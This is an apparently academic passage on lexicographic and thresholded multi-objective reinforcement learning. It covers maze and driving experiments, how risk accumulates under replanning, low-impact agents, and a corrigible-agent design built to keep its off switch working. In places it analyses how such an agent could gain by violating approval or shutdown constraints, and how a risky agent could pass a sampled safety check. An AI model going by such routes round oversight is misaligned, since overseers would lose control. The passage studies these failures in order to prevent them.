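1. It runs the current policy once, then calculates a total and an estimated gradient for each goal.
2. It selects the most important goal whose total is below its threshold. If there is none, it selects the last goal.
3. It adjusts the selected gradient to avoid harming more important goals.
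4. It changes the parameters slightly in the resulting direction.

The third step uses their Lexicographic Projection Algorithm. Let a be the gradient of a goal that already meets its threshold, and g the gradient of the goal to improve. If the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, following g would lower the first goal. The simplest remedy is to remove the part of g that points against a. With a = (1, 0) and g = (−1, 1), this leaves (0, 1), which is perpendicular to a.

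Such a direction is safe only for infinitely small steps. On a hill, a straight step along the contour line leads slightly downhill, because the contour curves away. The algorithm therefore requires an angle of at most 90° − Δ with a, where Δ sets the safety margin. These directions form a cone around a, and the algorithm takes the point in the cone nearest to g. With Δ = 10°, the direction in the example is about (0.14, 0.80), which slightly improves the first goal as well. When several goals already meet their thresholds, the algorithm projects onto their cones one after another. If the result falls outside any of the cones, it reports that no acceptable direction exists.

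Tercan and Prabhu prove that small enough steps improve the selected goal without worsening the more important ones, until no sufficiently cautious direction remains. The proof assumes that each goal is a smooth, concave function of the parameters, like a single rounded hill. The expected totals of a neural network policy generally do not meet this assumption, so the guarantee does not apply to the learning agent.

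They also tested the projection on two simple functions of two variables, without any learning. The search ended with the first function at −0.450, above its threshold of −0.5, and the second at −0.580. A second search, which ignored goals that were comfortably above their thresholds, ended at −0.496 and −0.554, but its path zigzagged and repeatedly dipped below the threshold. For the functions as printed, the second could reach about −0.44 without violating the threshold, so both searches stopped short of the best solution.

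### Results in two other mazes

For the learning experiments, Tercan and Prabhu used new mazes instead of the two in which they had shown that TLQ fails. They trained the agent ten times in each maze, with different random seeds, and counted a training run as successful if the final policy followed the desired kind of route in 90 of 100 test runs.

One maze, a grid of three columns and five rows, has the same two goals as the small maze. The shortest route takes five steps and crosses a penalty cell, and the shortest penalty-free route takes nine. The threshold for reaching the exit was 0.5. After 4,000 practice runs, four of the ten agents had learned to reach the exit without a penalty.

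In one successful training run, the agent at first reached the exit often, then less often, and finally improved on both goals together. Tercan and Prabhu think that it went through a phase of trying policies that do nothing. This agent therefore also seems to have moved toward standing still, but the method corrected this because the agent was reaching the exit less often. Four of the ten training runs succeeded, but with so few runs the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is wide, from about 12% to 74%.

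The other maze is one column wider, and its goals are in the reverse order. The first goal counts penalties, plus a reward of 1 at the exit, and the second is to arrive quickly. The first goal is a path goal with a threshold, the type that TLQ also fails on in the toll example.

| Route | Steps | Total for the first goal |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5 | −4 |
| Compromise | 9 | −3 |
| Careful | 11 | 1 |

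The desired route was the compromise, which no weighted sum of the goals would select. Seven of the ten agents learned it.

If the threshold is −3 and applies to each run, the compromise is optimal because it is the fastest route that meets the threshold. If the threshold applies to the expected total, as in Tercan and Prabhu's definition, a policy that randomly chooses the fast route 80% of the time and the careful one 20% of the time is better. Its expected total is also −3, but it takes only 6.2 steps on average.

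The algorithm does not clearly follow either criterion. It compares the threshold with the total from the latest run alone, so after a low total it works on the first objective even if the policy's average is high enough. This may be why it learned the compromise instead of the mixture.

Tercan and Prabhu left TLQ out of both maze experiments because they had already argued that it fails on such goals. The results show that their method can learn these tasks, but include no measured comparison with TLQ. The only randomness in the mazes comes from the agent's own choices, so the experiments don't test the problems in Haviv's example or Space Traders.

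### The fruit tree and later methods

They did compare the methods on Fruit Tree Navigation, a standard test with six goals. The agent chooses left or right five times and arrives at one of 32 fruits, each with its own amounts of six nutrients. In results averaged over three random seeds, Lexicographic REINFORCE found the desired fruit when Δ had a suitable value. Neither TLQ nor the simpler projection with Δ = 0, which Uchibe and Doya proposed in 2008, found it. The result was sensitive to Δ, which the user has to choose.

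Postponement can't explain TLQ's failure in this test, because every run ends after five choices. With exact values and no discounting, TLQ's filter would lead to the right fruit, since it keeps only branches that contain a fruit not yet ruled out. More likely causes are errors in the learned estimates or in how the thresholds were set. Tercan and Prabhu suggest that TLQ may have more trouble as the number of goals grows, but a single task with three seeds is weak evidence for this.

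The later *LPPG-RL* also removes conflicts between gradients, but it does so by finding the direction closest to the lowest-priority gradient among those that satisfy all the higher-priority conditions together, instead of projecting once for each goal. It reports better performance and stability than Lexicographic Projection in a two-dimensional navigation task. Its main criticism of the earlier method is that the thresholds depend on the scale of the rewards and need repeated tuning. But it replaces the fixed thresholds with a small allowed loss from the best value, zero by default, so it mostly solves a strict lexicographic problem instead of a thresholded one.

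Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, apply a similar idea to language models that solve mathematics problems. They first train specialist models for goals such as correct answers, sound reasoning and brevity. For each response from the model in training, the teacher is the specialist for the most important goal on which the response falls short. The method then removes the parts of the teacher's correction that oppose more important specialists. With four specialists, the model kept about 90% of the gains in accuracy and correct reasoning, compared with about 57% for the next best method they tested. The model has about 30 billion parameters, so this result supports the use of priorities in a much larger model than the maze agents. Jang and colleagues do not claim that the resulting policy is optimal, and they note that a single round of this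 removal can leave conflicts between the higher-priority goals.

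## Urban driving: allowed losses in place of fixed thresholds

Anyone who sets a fixed threshold has to know what level is attainable. "Arrive within 20 minutes" gives no guidance to a driver who is 40 minutes away. Slack avoids this by allowing a loss relative to the best attainable value, as in "take at most 10 seconds longer than the fastest route, and within that margin do as little manual driving as possible". Some policy always qualifies, because the fastest route does. In the maze, a single slack for all states could not produce the detour. Driving also raises the question of how much an agent loses in total if it gives up a little at each of many steps.

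### How each goal restricts the next

Wray and colleagues designed their model for a car that can drive itself on main roads but needs a human driver elsewhere. An attentive driver's first goal is to arrive quickly, with a slack of 10 seconds to allow for taking roads where the car can drive itself. A tired driver's first goal is to avoid manual driving, so the order of the goals depends on the state.

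Their algorithm, lexicographic value iteration, handles the goals one at a time. Let A₁(s) be the set of all actions in state s, and Q₁(s, a) the value for the first goal if the agent takes action a and then pursues that goal as well as possible. Once these values have converged, the algorithm keeps the actions

A₂(s) = { a in A₁(s) : maxₐ′ Q₁(s, a′) − Q₁(s, a) ≤ η₁ },

where η₁ is the loss the agent may accept in a single state. It then solves the ordinary Bellman equation for the second goal using only the actions in A₂, filters those with η₂, and so on. With every η at zero, this is the strict order.

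Since the order changes when the driver gets tired, the plan for the attentive states depends on what the car will do in the tired ones, and perhaps vice versa. Wray and colleagues prove convergence assuming that the group of states with the largest error settles first and then stays fixed. They also prove that the result is an equilibrium of a game in which each group of states is a player, much like the equilibrium among successive selves in Haviv's example.

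The algorithm was tested on road maps of parts of ten American cities. On the New York map, with 3,608 states, it took about 16,200 seconds, compared with 14,500 for a weighted sum. A graphics processor cut the algorithm's time to 526 seconds. In an example from Boston, the policy sent an attentive driver along a fairly direct route and a tired one along a longer route where the car could drive itself.

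### A small loss at every step

As in the maze, the value Q₁(s, a) ignores what the agent will give up at later steps. Let D be the largest total loss on the first goal from any state. The agent loses at most η now and at most γD later, so

D ≤ η + γD, and therefore D ≤ η/(1 − γ).

The total loss is at most η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ), where η is the loss allowed per step and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the total loss can reach 100 times the loss allowed per step. Wray and colleagues therefore set η = (1 − γ)δ, where δ is the total loss the user will accept. For lower-priority goals, the same bound holds relative to the best value attainable with the actions that passed the earlier filters.

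*Autonomous Driving*, a master's thesis by Li (2019), gives an example of how such losses add up. In a single state, an agent can end the run with a reward of 0 or −10, or stay for a reward of −1 and choose again. With a slack of 2 per step, the filter rejects ending with −10 but lets the agent stay. If the agent stays forever and γ = 0.9, its total discounted reward is also −10. To keep the total loss within 2, the slack per step would have to be 0.2, which rules out staying.

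The safe setting leaves little room for the second goal. With γ = 0.99, a total slack of 10 seconds allows a loss of 0.1 seconds at each junction. In Wray and colleagues' model, every junction adds 5 seconds for traffic lights and turns, so a detour through one extra junction adds at least 50 times the allowance before discounting. On a trip with 20 junctions, the driver could lose at most 1.8 of the 10 seconds. Wray and colleagues describe their bound as a worst case that users may relax in practice. A larger slack at each junction would permit more detours but would no longer guarantee the 10-second limit.

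### One allowance for the whole trip

Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein corrected this later in 2015, in *Revisiting Multi-Objective MDPs with Relaxed Lexicographic Preferences*. That paper showed that a policy from the state-by-state filter can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy within the total slack, according to *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (Miura, Wray and Zilberstein, 2022). For example, suppose a single detour adds 5 seconds and saves an hour of manual driving. It fits within the total slack of 10 seconds, but the filter rejects it because it exceeds the 0.1 seconds allowed at each state. The filter would reject the detour no matter how much manual driving it saved.

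Pineda and colleagues proposed applying the slack to the expected total from the starting state:

1. Find the best attainable value V₁* for the first goal.
2. Among all policies worth at least V₁* − δ₁ on the first goal, find the best value V₂* for the second.
3. Among the policies that also reach V₂* − δ₂ on the second goal, find the best value for the third, and so on.

Every step after the first is a constrained decision process, which a planner can solve by linear programming. The best policy from one step always meets the limits of the next, so there is always a policy that meets them, which isn't guaranteed when the limits are chosen by hand.

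Miura and colleagues prove that at least one best policy is certain to reach its destination if two conditions hold. Some policy must be certain to reach the destination from every state, and every policy that might fail to reach it must have an infinite cost on the first goal. Assigning a cost to every minute of travel meets the second condition and rules out the endless waiting that trapped the courier.

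As on the toll trip, the best policy may have to choose at random, and the slack then limits only an average.

Pineda and colleagues proved that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. According to *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a single limit is enough to make constrained problems this hard.

Miura and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulations. In a search and rescue task, the state-by-state filter jumped between saving time and saving fuel as the slack increased, while the total slack allowed a finer balance. On one racetrack, the filter did not sacrifice any time for smoother or safer driving, but the two methods differed little on those goals. On two other tracks, both methods achieved similar values. The filter's losses are unlimited in the worst case, but they were often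 modest in these tests.

Using the total slack takes more computation, because the linear program covers every state. The larger rescue problems had at least about 88 million states, and the program solved none of them within an hour. Miura and colleagues' method, which generates states only as needed, solved 17 to 28 of 30 problems in each setting, typically generating a few thousand states.

### The starting point still matters

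A slack on the total does not restore Bellman's principle. Suppose the agent in Haviv's example may spend up to 3 percentage points more time in bad states than the lowest attainable share. From x, actions a and b lead to 12.5% and 15%. The difference is 2.5 points, so both are acceptable and b wins on reward. From y, they lead to 5% and 10%. The difference is 5 points, so the agent has to take a. (With the fixed limit of 12.5%, the answers were the other way round.)

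Slack removes one source of the trouble. Chain 1 adds the same amount of bad time to both options from x, so it no longer affects the choice, whereas it could determine the choice under the fixed limit. But an agent at x reaches y only half the time, so it counts only half of the extra bad time from b.

Replanning also renews the allowance, just as it restarted the deadline in the maze. If a driver has a slack of 10 seconds and replans after each 8-second detour, five detours can leave the driver 40 seconds behind the original fastest route.

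The state-by-state filter avoids both problems. It accepts the same actions wherever the run started, and its bound already allows for a loss at every later step. But it rules out many detours that the total slack would permit.

### A learning driver at an intersection

Li and Czarnecki used state-by-state slack in an agent that learns to drive in a traffic simulator. The car approaches a crossing of a major and a minor road, with random traffic and a random route. It can accelerate or brake at three strengths, hold its speed or change lanes. It has four goals, in this order:

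1. **Valid lane changes.** A fixed rule removes changes into lanes that do not exist and changes inside an intersection.
2. **Safety.** The agent receives −1 for a collision, or when it is less than three seconds from one and still closing in.
3. **Traffic rules.** It loses up to 1 for failing to give way or for being in the wrong lane for its turn, and a small amount for not proceeding when it has right of way.
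4. **Comfort and speed.** A fixed rule favours accelerating up to the speed limit and avoids extreme actions and lane changes.

The agent learns only the second and third goals, using neural networks to estimate the values.

Li and Czarnecki dropped the capped update of 1998 partly because of the biases described in the donkey example, and partly because neural networks make errors. Suppose the safety threshold is −0.2 and γ = 0.99. In a safe state, the capped value should be exactly −0.2. But the update multiplies the next state's estimate by 0.99, so the result is correct only if that estimate is at least −0.202. An error of just over 0.002 is enough to make a safe state look unsafe, and Li and Czarnecki describe learned values as very inaccurate in practice. With uncapped values and slack, an error that shifts all the estimates in a state equally does not change which action is chosen.

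During training they set the slack for safety to 0.2, then adjusted it by hand before testing. They give the same bound of η/(1 − γ) on the total loss, but for a slack of this size the bound offers no useful protection. In units of one collision penalty, the largest total losses are:

| Slack per step | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
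| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

A slack of 0.2 can make even a single decision dangerous. If braking carries a 1% risk of an immediate collision and pulling out carries a 20% risk, both actions are within the slack, and the agent chooses between them based on traffic rules or comfort.

With γ = 0.99, the slack would have to be 0.0001 to keep the total loss within a hundredth of a collision. The network would then have to distinguish values that differ by only 0.0001, compared with 0.002 for the capped update. In busy traffic, few actions would be that close in safety, so the lower goals would seldom affect the choice. A slack large enough to give those goals real influence makes the bound too loose to be a useful safety guarantee.

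The bound assumes the largest permitted loss at every step, but the total loss may be much smaller for a car. On an empty road all actions are about equally safe, and just before a crash braking may be so much safer than the alternatives that only braking falls within the allowed loss. A moderate slack is therefore plausible for driving, but it depends on accurate estimates in the moments before a crash, which a well-trained agent rarely meets. The bound cannot confirm that such a slack works, so it has to be tested.

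Li and Czarnecki's warning about small local imperfections is about the fixed-threshold method, but Li's later example of an agent that keeps staying for −1 shows that the warning also applies to slack.

### Results against a single reward

They compared agents with ordered goals with an agent that learned from a weighted sum of the rewards, over 1,000 random test trips.

| Agent | Collisions | Failures to give way | Turning violations |
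|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
| Ordered goals | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Ordered goals, separate estimate for each vehicle | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| The same agent on an unfamiliar ring road | 3.5% | 0.4% | – |

The best agent estimated the danger from each surrounding vehicle separately and used the worst estimate. It reached a good policy in 500,000 training steps, compared with 3 million for the simpler agent with ordered goals. This improvement came from the design of the network, so comparing 10.9% with 32.9% is a fairer test of ordered goals.

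The agents in that comparison also differed in several ways at once. Those with ordered goals had fixed rules for lane changes and comfort, slack adjusted by hand, and the ability to explore one goal at a time. Li and Czarnecki tried other weights for the single reward without a clear improvement, though they accept that good weights might exist. They did not test a strict order, so the results do not show whether slack itself helped.

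The results date from 2018, and even the best agent collided in about one trip in 28. They show that an agent can learn ordered goals in fairly realistic traffic, but they provide little evidence about how safe a current system with slack would be.

### Keeping account of the slack

In his thesis, Li attributes the weakness of state-by-state slack to how it spreads the allowed loss over a trip. For a trip of T steps, a safe rule allows a loss of δ/T at each step, even if one large loss at the right moment would be worth more than many small ones. Li instead has the agent track the remaining slack. At each step, the agent divides this slack by γ and subtracts the loss it expects from its next choice, as the toll driver did with a discounted budget. The policy depends on history only through the remaining slack, the current state, and the previous state and action.

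This method can miss acceptable policies when chance is involved, although Li presents it as exact. Suppose a driver with 10 seconds of slack has an equal chance of ending up on either of two roads. One junction later, the first road offers a detour that adds 15 seconds, and the second offers none. Without discounting, the detour adds 7.5 seconds on average, which is within the slack. Li's method carries 10 seconds of slack onto each road, so it rejects the 15-second detour. Chow and Pavone's method would accept the detour because the agent can give one road a larger share of the slack.

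The method also needs the transition probabilities, and at each step it has to choose an action for every state that might come next. Li proposes a simpler version for learning agents, which subtracts the loss in the state that actually occurs. It needs no transition probabilities but misses more policies. The thesis has no experiments with either version.

### Driving and robotics since 2022

*Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (2022) generalises slack from a single ranking to a network of goals. Each link has its own slack, the amount one goal may lose so that another can improve. A single chain gives the lexicographic model with slack, and a fan gives an ordinary constrained process.

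*Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) develops Wray and colleagues' other idea, that the order of goals can depend on the situation. A separate step in the planner resolves conflicts between the policies for different situations. In one test, an underwater robot collects chemical samples, tries not to damage coral and saves its battery by avoiding eddies, and the order of these goals depends on where it is. Another test uses an adapted version of the semi-autonomous car.

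In *Beyond Scalar Rewards: Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Preordered Objectives for Safe and Reliable Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) have a self-driving agent compare distributions of possible returns instead of averages. The agent learns a distribution for each action and goal, and keeps the actions whose distributions no other action dominates. Lower-priority goals can then influence the choice without a fixed threshold. But two actions can both be kept and still differ in average safety, so small losses could again add up over a trip.

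Accumulation matters less when the first goal is not a sum over time. *Hierarchical Task Model Predictive Control for Sequential Mobile Manipulation Tasks* (2026) tests a robot with an arm on a moving base. The robot's first task is to keep its hand on a set path, and its second is to move the base as required. Raising the tolerance for the hand from 1 millimetre to 1 centimetre could improve the second task at the expense of the first, but the loss was temporary because a hand that is a centimetre off its path can return to it the next moment.

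*Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) applies the tolerance to a whole path. The planner first maximises the robot's smallest distance from any obstacle, then shortens the path as far as the tolerance allows. In tests with 10 seconds of planning time, its final paths stayed within the tolerance and approached the shortest length, while a planner without the second stage found equally safe paths of widely varying lengths. The first goal counts only the narrowest gap, so passing slightly closer to ten obstacles is no worse on that goal than passing that close to one.

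## Safety limits in agents that replan

When an agent replans repeatedly under a safety limit, a small permitted risk can grow into a likely accident. Suppose an agent works through 100 stages and makes a new plan at each one. A plan is acceptable if it carries at most a 1% risk of a serious accident from that point on. If every plan puts the whole 1% in the next stage, each plan meets the limit when the agent makes it, but the agent takes a 1% risk 100 times. Its probability of avoiding an accident is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so its total risk is about 63%.

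The total also depends on when the plans take the risk.

| Limit | When each plan takes the risk | Risk per stage | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewed at each stage | All in the next stage | 1% | 63% |
| Renewed at each stage | Evenly over the remaining stages | 0.01% at first, 1% at the end | 5.1% |
| Renewed at each stage | All in the last stage | 0, then 1% | 1% |
| Carried forward | Evenly over the remaining stages | 0.01% | 1% |

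An agent that carries its limit forward subtracts the risk it has already taken. If its allowance is B and the next stage has a risk of p, it has (B − p)/(1 − p) left after getting through that stage without an accident. With an allowance of 1%, a stage with a 0.4% risk leaves about 0.6%, and a stage with a 1% risk leaves nothing. This is the remaining limit from Haviv's example, applied to accidents.

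Spreading the risk evenly protects the agent only if there is a last stage. An agent that always plans 100 stages ahead can take a risk of 0.01% at every stage without the risk of any one plan exceeding 1%. After 10,000 stages, its total risk is again 63%.

### Limits on side effects in gridworlds

*Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (Vamplew, Foale et al., 2021) presents agents that do a task while disturbing their surroundings as little as possible. The measure of disturbance is a potential, a number that depends only on the environment's current state. At each step, the reward for the impact goal is the change in the potential. If an open door lowers the potential by 1, opening it gives −1 and closing it gives +1. Over a whole run, these rewards add up to the final potential minus the starting potential, so opening a door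 and closing it again adds 0 to the total.

The original experiments used several rules based on lexicographic orders to combine the task and the impact goal. *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) describes two ways to place the thresholds. One rule caps only the impact goal, just as the courier's threshold capped only safety. The other caps both goals, and the agent exceeds either threshold only after reaching both. The first rule performed best in the original experiments, and Smith and colleagues used it as their baseline.

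There are four small worlds, and in each the agent's task reward omits a side effect that its designer cares about:

- **Doors.** The agent can reach its goal in 6 moves by leaving doors open, in 8 by closing them behind it, or in 10 by going round. A hidden score subtracts 10 for an open door, so 8 moves is best.
- **Sokoban.** A box blocks the way. Pushing it into a corner is quick but irreversible, and pushing it aside takes more steps.
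- **Breakable bottles.** The agent has to deliver two bottles. If it carries both at once, it has a 10% chance of dropping one on each square along the way, so crossing three squares gives a 27% chance of a breakage. Carrying them one at a time is safe but slower.
- **Unbreakable bottles.** The layout is the same, but the agent can pick up what it drops.

Smith and colleagues trained each agent 100 times for 5,000 runs in modified versions of these worlds. After training, the agent with a threshold on impact did about as well as the best alternative. They then multiplied the impact rewards by various factors without changing the threshold. The table gives the agent's average hidden score during training.

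| Impact rewards multiplied by | Doors | Sokoban | Breakable bottles | Unbreakable bottles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.49 | −14.97 | 1.46 | 28.79 |
| 0.1 | −0.63 | −14.95 | 1.41 | 28.72 |
| 1 | 3.87 | 10.76 | 1.81 | 27.09 |
| 10 | 3.63 | 10.72 | −0.22 | 23.37 |
| 100 | 2.82 | 10.49 | −0.48 | 14.60 |

Shrinking the impact rewards makes real damage look smaller than the threshold, and the score in Sokoban falls sharply. Enlarging them acts like a stricter threshold, which lowers the score most in the bottle worlds. Multiplying the task rewards by the same factors made little difference, because task rewards cannot outweigh an impact goal that is below its threshold. By contrast, an agent using a weighted sum scored −14.97 in Sokoban with the original rewards and 10.82 when the task rewards were a hundredth as large. With a threshold, the designer therefore doesn't need to scale the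 task rewards correctly, but still has to scale the impact measure correctly.

The threshold can also make a learner stall. While the agent still takes random actions, any attempt to finish the task may carry too much risk of a side effect, so it stops making progress until it explores less. Vamplew and colleagues also report that noisy value estimates interfere with this kind of action selection, the problem that later appeared in Space Traders. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024, revised April 2026) treats sensitivity to overestimated values as a general issue for such learners.

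In this design, replanning renews the limit if the agent compares only future impact with the threshold, but not if it also includes past impact. Suppose the threshold is −0.5 and the agent has just walked through a door it opened. If it counts only future impact, leaving the door open scores 0 and passes, so it walks on. If it also counts past impact, leaving the door open scores −1 and fails, while closing it scores 0 and passes.

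When impact is measured by changes in a potential, the agent can calculate its impact so far by comparing the current state with the starting state, whereas with most rewards it would have to store the running total. This works because the changes add up to the difference in potential between the two states. It is consistent with the simpler state space that Vamplew and colleagues list among the benefits of their measure. But when the agent's final state depends on chance, a limit on average impact can still fail as it did in Space Traders.

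### Safety terms combined in a weighted sum

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) presents a design for corrigible agents, which accept correction and shutdown. A corrigible agent shuts down when asked, doesn't interfere with the off switch, doesn't try to bring about its own shutdown, builds only corrigible sub-agents, and otherwise does its task. The design ranks five objectives from most to least important: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task.

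Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, but it is a sum with weights α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅ and no thresholds. If the task term lies between −B and B, and the smallest nonzero penalty for an irreversible effect is c, the weights must satisfy

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B/c) α₅.

With B = 1 and c = 1, the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 are enough. The task can change the sum by at most 2, while an irreversible effect lowers it by 3, so in a single round the agent never gains by sacrificing safety for the task. Nayebi proves that in this case every optimal policy waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and has no irreversible effect.

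The weights must be larger if c is smaller. The impact term uses the agent's expectations, so a 1% chance of losing an option counts as a penalty of 0.01. To prevent the agent from taking such a risk for the sake of the task, α₄ must be more than 200 times α₅.

Over many rounds, a violation now could improve every later round, and the sum of these gains might exceed the penalty. Nayebi therefore requires each safety margin, which is the least that correcting a violation gains within one round, to be larger than

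2(α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅) γ/(1 − γ).

This is the most that all later rewards can change. With the weights above, the smallest margin is 1 and the five terms add up to 20, so the condition is 40γ/(1 − γ) < 1. The discount factor must therefore be below about 0.024, so the agent gives almost no weight to anything beyond the next round.

Changing the weights does not help much, because when c = 1 the discount factor γ must be below 1/9 whatever the weights. The margin for irreversible effects is less than α₄, and the first four weights add up to more than 4α₄, so the condition requires 8γ/(1 − γ) < 1. Nayebi says that all the margins are attainable in this case for discount factors below 1/3, but that calculation raises one weight at a time and does not account for the three larger weights, which must eventually rise with α₄. For higher discount factors, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards,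 which can help only if it reduces the later gains by more than it reduces the margins.

When the condition holds, an agent with exact rewards and perfect planning never acts without approval, lies or has an irreversible effect. (The printed proof subtracts the possible later gains even from runs in which the agent does nothing wrong. It works if one subtracts them only from runs that the correction changes.) With errors, the bound on the probability of failure within T rounds is proportional to the size of the errors multiplied by

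1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹.

For γ = 0.02 and five rounds, this factor is about 6.4 million. The bound grows so quickly because a violation in the fifth round has almost no effect on the discounted total, so a nearly optimal plan can still allow one.

Nayebi also models a gradual loss of control with a meter that runs from 0 to 1. Provided no failure occurs, the probability that the meter ever exceeds λ in T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2T). For λ = 0.5 and 100 rounds, this bound is 99.9%, which is too weak to be useful. The third guarantee, that people are better off with the agent than without it, holds only if the expected task reward is exactly at its maximum in every round.

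This agent maximises the expected total of a single number, so it has no risk allowance for replanning to renew. If it replans with the same weights, it confirms its earlier plan. But a consistent plan can still be unsafe. If the weights are too small for the risks in the environment, the agent may accept a 1% risk at each of 100 stages from the outset, because the expected gains exceed the expected penalties.

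Nayebi also considers how to check an agent after somebody has tampered with it. No program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether a violation will ever happen, as Nayebi proves, so the paper instead proposes a check over a limited number of steps. The checker simulates the agent many times, adds noise to protect privacy, and classifies the agent as safe if the estimated probability of a violation is below a quarter.

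The paper's definition of safety requires the probability of a violation to be zero, but this procedure would almost always pass an agent with a 1% chance of one. It would also pass the same agent at each of 100 successive inspections, by which time the total risk would be 63%. The procedure can be used to distinguish an agent that never fails from one that nearly always does, but finer distinctions require a stricter cut-off and more simulations.

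### Targets that average back

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) start from a target instead of a ranking. The user specifies a range of acceptable expected totals, such as at most 1% damage and at least 90% success, and the agent's expected totals must fall within it. A target can cover several quantities, provided that the average of any two acceptable results is also acceptable. They avoid maximisation because an agent that maximises a badly specified goal may take extreme actions.

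The agent passes its target forward in two steps:

1. In the current state, it sets a target for each action it might take and chooses a probability for each, so that the average of these targets lies within the current one.
2. After it acts, it sets a target for the state that results. The rule for doing this ensures that the rewards from the step, plus the targets for all possible next states, average back to a result within the action's target.

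The second step works because the agent compares its target with the results of a few reference policies. Suppose a robot is equally likely to enter a crowded hall or an empty one. A slow plan carries no risk of damage in either hall. A fast plan carries a 6% risk in the crowded hall and 2% in the empty one, or 4% on average. A target of 1% total risk is a quarter of the way from the slow plan's average risk to the fast plan's. The robot uses the same fraction in each hall, so its target becomes 1.5% in the crowded hall and 0.5% in the empty one, which average to 1%. In either hall, it can meet the target by using the fast plan with probability 0.25.

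When the target is a range, the agent moves a copy of it to the new position and shrinks the copy until every part is attainable. The agent therefore never arrives in a state with a target it can't meet, a problem that can easily arise when an agent applies a fixed limit everywhere.

Dima and colleagues prove that if some policy meets the original target, their method can meet it too. The guarantee applies to expected totals from the starting state, not to single runs, and it assumes a finite environment that the agent knows completely and in which no state can occur twice. If the target is unattainable from the start, the thresholded order favors the policy that gets closest to it, but their method has no equivalent rule.

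The agent carries the limit forward, as in Chow and Pavone's method, but the calculation is much easier because it divides its allowance by a fixed rule instead of searching for the most rewarding split. The computation at each step grows linearly with the number of actions and polynomially with the number of quantities in the target. The agent can use its remaining freedom for other purposes, such as avoiding states from which a malfunction could have very unpredictable effects. The objection from the lottery example applies here too, because a rare state can still receive a loose target.

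### When the agent loses its record

A carried limit depends on an accurate record of the risk still allowed. If the robot restarts in the empty hall and reloads the original target of 1%, it uses the fast plan there half the time. The total risk is then 0.5 × 1.5% + 0.5 × 1% = 1.25%. The error is small because it happens only once and only in one hall. An agent that reloads a 1% limit after each of 100 risky stages behaves like the agent in the opening example, even if its planning method is correct.

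A safer default is to assume after a restart that none of the risk allowance is left and take the least risky plan. In the empty hall this reduces the total risk to 0.75%. With a single limit on risk, the default can never push the total above the original limit, because the target the agent lost was attainable and so was at least as high as the lowest attainable risk. However, the agent performs worse, and one that restarts often would behave as if it had a strict safety priority. If the target also requires a 90% chance of success, the default can violate that requirement, because the least risky plan may be to do nothing.

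An agent can also do without a record. As on the toll trip, some policy without memory gives the same expected totals from the start, a fact that Dima and colleagues also use in their proof. For the robot, this policy is "use the fast plan with probability 0.25 in either hall". A designer could compute it in advance and store it, and a restarted robot would only have to recognise which hall it is in. The robot must follow the stored policy rather than work out a new one from the original target. This approach does not extend to limits on each run.

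The impact agents can recover their record from the environment if they still know its starting state. If a restarted agent takes the current state as its new starting point, it treats an open door as normal and closing it as a disturbance. A robot allowed to displace one object per run could displace 100 objects in 100 restarts.

Nayebi's agent has no allowance to lose in a restart, but it sees only part of its environment and relies on past observations. If it restarts without them, it may misjudge which actions are reversible. The proofs do not cover this case because shutdown in the model is permanent. The impact term also measures the change at each step, regardless of direction. If it includes whether a door is shut, opening the door and closing it again incurs twice the penalty of opening it and leaving it open. The term therefore gives the agent a reason not to repair damage, whether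 or not it has restarted.

Copying an agent has the same effect as renewing its limit. Nayebi requires every sub-agent to inherit the five terms unchanged, which is harmless when the terms are weighted. But if an agent had a 1% allowance and gave each of ten sub-agents the same allowance, the total could approach 10%. To prevent this, the agent has to divide its allowance among the copies, or the copies have to use a shared record of how much has been used.

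Interrupting an agent can itself be dangerous, for example if an operator stops a robot halfway across a road. A stored policy or a carried limit accounts for that risk only if the model includes the interruption as a possible next state.

### Limits that hold in every state

Another way to avoid relying on a record is to require that the agent's future risk stay within 1% from every state it may be in. Unlike a test of the new plan in each state, this requirement covers everything the agent will actually do, including its later changes of plan. The agent in the opening example fails at the first stage, where its future risk is 63%. An agent that takes a 0.01% risk at each of the 100 stages passes, and so does one that takes a single 1% risk in the last stage.

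A person who meets the agent halfway through a run then has the same assurance as its operator had at the start. An inspector can check the limit without knowing how the agent got there or what else might have happened. Restarting the agent does no harm as long as it keeps the same policy.

A risk limit that applies anew in each state may be impossible to meet. Suppose the agent has a 0.1% chance of ending up on an icy bridge, where even the safest action carries a 5% risk of an accident. With that action, the bridge adds only 0.005 percentage points to the total risk. But no policy starting from the bridge can meet a 1% limit, so the problem has no solution if the limit must hold in every state. If it must hold only in states the agent may reach, the agent must avoid every route that could lead to the bridge, however long the detour.

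With a thresholded order, the agent would at least have a rule to follow on the bridge, which is to take the safest way off and ignore the task until it is off. But the original limit would no longer hold in every state, and an agent that met many such bridges could accumulate a large total risk.

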